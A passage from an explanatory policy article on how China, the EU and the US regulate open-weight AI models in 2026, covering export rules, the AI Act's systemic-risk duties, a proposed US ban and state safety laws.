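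The registration system has not stopped open releases so far. On 22 October, six days after the rule took effect, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. It is still unclear what companies must register. Colville gives the example of DeepInfer, software that DeepSeek published on 20 October to run models more efficiently. It isn't a model, but it might count as core technology because it speeds up a model that ranked first for use on OpenRouter.

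*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that a foreign customer can use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app without an export licence. Installing the same model on servers abroad counts as an export, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to control who holds the technology, but it does little about misuse through a hosted account, which the developer's service safeguards have to catch.

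China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance for developers. It has no licensing system of its own and does not determine whether a particular model may be published. China's binding rules on generative AI are more developed for services hosted inside the country, whose providers must also control political content.

### Did Beijing cause the autumn's restraint?

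Ding and Anderson describe Chinese developers as releasing models with weaker attack skills "following a government proposal", but the order of events doesn't by itself show that the proposal caused those decisions. Below are the main government signals and release decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Government | Developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Xi Jinping calls for open source and for AI that is secure and controllable | |
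| August | | Z.AI delays GLM-5.3's weights |
| September | Framework 3.0 | |
| 16 October | Draft export rules | |
| 24 October | | Moonshot introduces K3.1 Pro |
| Early November | The state planning agency says it is speeding up safety standards | Tencent launches Hy4; Moonshot publishes K3.1 Pro's weights |
| 16 November | | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without weights |
| 3 December | | DeepSeek publishes its risk policy |

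The draft's publication can't have caused Z.AI's delay two months earlier, and it probably didn't cause Moonshot's choice of training data either. But companies may have known the proposal was coming, so the date of an announcement doesn't reliably show when a company first felt the pressure. The ministry says it consulted leading companies before publishing, and in July Shen (2026) had already reported in the South China Morning Post that researchers expected the government to respond to stronger open models.

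The draft gives developers a plausible reason to reduce hacking ability, because it would ban the export of models that fall under its entry on malicious code, and a model that is bad at producing attack code is less likely to do so. It gives them less reason to withhold weights, because it would give open releases automatic licences. Moonshot published a model well above the two-trillion line while the consultation was still open. So if the export rules influenced anyone, they probably explain Moonshot's and Tencent's choice of training material better than Alibaba's decision to keep its flagship hosted.

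Earlier in 2026, before the rules existed, Alibaba offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, then returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8 and sought a share of other hosts' revenue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks business reasons best explain the API-only release, since Alibaba is a large cloud provider and wants customers for its other services. The same reasons could explain its decision about Qwen4-Max.

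Webster also gave reasons to doubt that Beijing wanted to end open releases. The government could have stopped Kimi K3 but did not, so officials evidently found the risk acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and foreign users, and they put pressure on American rivals' prices. Officials may also expect the Americans to run into new dangers first, which would give China time to react. Webster expected curbs only when the remaining security risk outweighed these benefits, and he noted that the government could ask for filtered training data instead of closed models.

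That is close to what Moonshot and Tencent did, but it doesn't prove that anyone asked them to. Ding and Anderson don't quote any company citing the rules as its reason. A dated internal decision or a change in training once the final rules appear would be better evidence. If the ministry dropped the entry on malicious code and the companies put the hacking material back, the case for government influence would be much stronger.

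### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks. Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open licence are exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

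The excuse disappears when a model has systemic risk, which in the Act means that its abilities are strong enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller ones. The developer then has to do four things, whether or not the weights are open:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it in tests
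- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its infrastructure against intruders

According to ChinaTalk's figures, the largest Chinese models used about twice as much computation as the EU threshold, so the Act presumes that they have systemic risk, although China's computing threshold would not cover them. The Act's duties for such models apply to foreign developers who put a model on the European market, even if it is free to download.

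The last duty doesn't suit open weights well, because a developer can protect the file from theft before release, but afterwards anyone can download it. The duty to reduce risk is more useful, because a developer assessing risk honestly would have to assume that users can remove the refusals. The Act doesn't require worst-case fine-tuning tests like OpenAI's, but the developer of a dangerous open model would struggle to justify testing only the release version. The Commission's code of practice gives companies a more detailed way to comply, but signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

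Someone who removes a model's safeguards rarely takes on the AI Act's duties for model providers. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest treating a person who modifies a model as its new provider if the change used more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The duties would normally stay with the original developer, though other laws may apply to what the person does with the altered model.

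Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end European access to a hosted model within hours, but for open weights it would remove the official download while people kept the copies they had.

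Developers have longer to comply, until August 2027, for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025, including Llama 4 and the original DeepSeek R1. By December 2026, enforcement powers had been in effect for only four months, which is very little time for a full investigation of a foreign developer, so the Act's effect on open releases was still mostly untested.

### The United States, from monitoring to a possible ban

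In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. It found too little evidence to justify limits, and recommended building the ability to collect evidence and act on it later. The models of the time were much weaker than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so the advice is better read as a judgement about 2024 than as a permanent endorsement of open releases.

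The US government's strongest intervention since then concerned hosted models. In its June 2026 order against Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated an AI model as an item under export law and giving foreigners access to it as an export. Mayer Brown (2026) calls both steps novel. This approach is nearly the opposite of China's draft, which exempts API access and focuses on transfers of the technology itself. The department had withdrawn the order by early July, according to a trade digest from Shenzhen's commerce bureau (2026).

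Even a short restriction on hosted models can make open ones more attractive, because the US government can shut off an American service overnight but cannot disable weights that a foreign company already holds. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected the order to "push scale for Chinese open-source models".

A month later, on 20 July, reports said that some American officials were weighing a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the arrival of Kimi K3 set off the industry's campaign against restrictions. By 24 July, 77 organisations had signed the letter defending open weights, and Anthropic published its own position three days later (PPC Land, 2026).

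The officials' complaints were only partly about safety. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of improperly using American models to build K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions for this kind of distillation. A ban aimed at unfair copying would not cover an equally dangerous model that a Chinese company had trained without such copying, or an American one.

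### What Anthropic asked for instead

Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models a public good when they lack dangerous abilities. Anthropic had not signed the industry letter, partly because Amodei disagreed with its claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused the company of trying to hobble Chinese competitors.

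Amodei argues that a ban would restrict the wrong people. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build a more powerful model than the United States has and use it for war or repression. Such a government could train the model in secret and never publish it, so restricting American companies' use of open weights would be irrelevant. He also fears misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and faults in the models themselves, and he accepts that open weights are somewhat riskier in these respects. But he replies that would-be attackers are seldom law-abiding American companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'*.

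He asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so the company still has a commercial interest in the proposals. The third would also bind Anthropic. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which also thinks regulation should depend more on a model's ability and risk than on its openness, describes the proposals as narrower than a ban.

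Testing could still turn into a ban for some open models. Suppose an open model and a hosted one are equally good at attacking networks. If the examiner tests both with their refusals on, the open model may pass because of a safeguard its users can remove in minutes. If the examiner removes the refusals, the two models get the same score, but the hosted one still has filters and account checks. A regulator could reasonably approve the hosted release and refuse the open one. That may be the right decision, but a testing law has to define failure, and its supporters should admit that this will sometimes mean keeping weights private.

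Federal vetting remained voluntary that summer. Mandatory federal testing had been proposed, and Senator Mark Warner also supported it for the most advanced models.

### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

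Meta released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own framework. SB 53 would fix part of that problem, because a company covered by the law can no longer keep all of its assessment private. But California doesn't set the level of risk at which a company must withhold weights, so a developer could publish a weak framework, follow it faithfully and release a dangerous model.

California's law uses the same computing threshold as China's draft, so it would not have applied to Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's models even if the state could easily enforce it in China. New York's RAISE Act is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the deadline was not yet binding in December 2026.

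### How far each instrument reaches

A government can target the people who use a model, the company that exports it, or the developer before release. None of these measures retrieves copies people have already downloaded, but their other effects differ.

| Instrument | Effect on weights already public | Effect on a developer abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on use | Law-abiding companies in that country stop using them | Loses customers there but can keep publishing |
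| Export control | None under China's draft, once the technology is public | None, unless the developer's own government adopts it or it depends on controlled imports |
| Required testing | Can show defenders what they face | Applies if the developer wants legal access to that market |
| Required publication | Can give users better information | The same, and easier to satisfy without changing the model |

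If the United States banned the use of Kimi K3, an Ohio hospital that runs the model on its own machines would have to replace it. A criminal group running the same model on rented servers would keep using it, because the group is already breaking the law. The government could strengthen the ban by ordering American hosting sites and cloud companies to drop the model, but that would mainly stop careless attackers.

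Export controls are strongest just before a model is first uploaded. The Chinese government can refuse a licence to a company in Hangzhou, which the US and the EU cannot do, but under the current draft it plans to approve most open releases automatically. US law cannot readily fill this gap because it also generally exempts published technology from export controls, and it has even less power over technology that a Chinese company developed and published itself.

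Testing can change the decision to release if the government can delay a model that fails. Otherwise, the developer is free to ignore the result. A foreign developer can also avoid the rules by leaving the market. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withheld rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but people there could still obtain copies. Rules that require developers to publish information about their models restrain releases even less, but they are easier to impose and can help security teams assess a model that has already been released.

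A model released openly in one permissive country becomes available everywhere, so required testing works well only if the main producers of open models agree to it. Amodei accepts that China has to be among them. Until then, users elsewhere depend on the US and Chinese governments. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that Indian companies building on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models face uncertainty over future releases.
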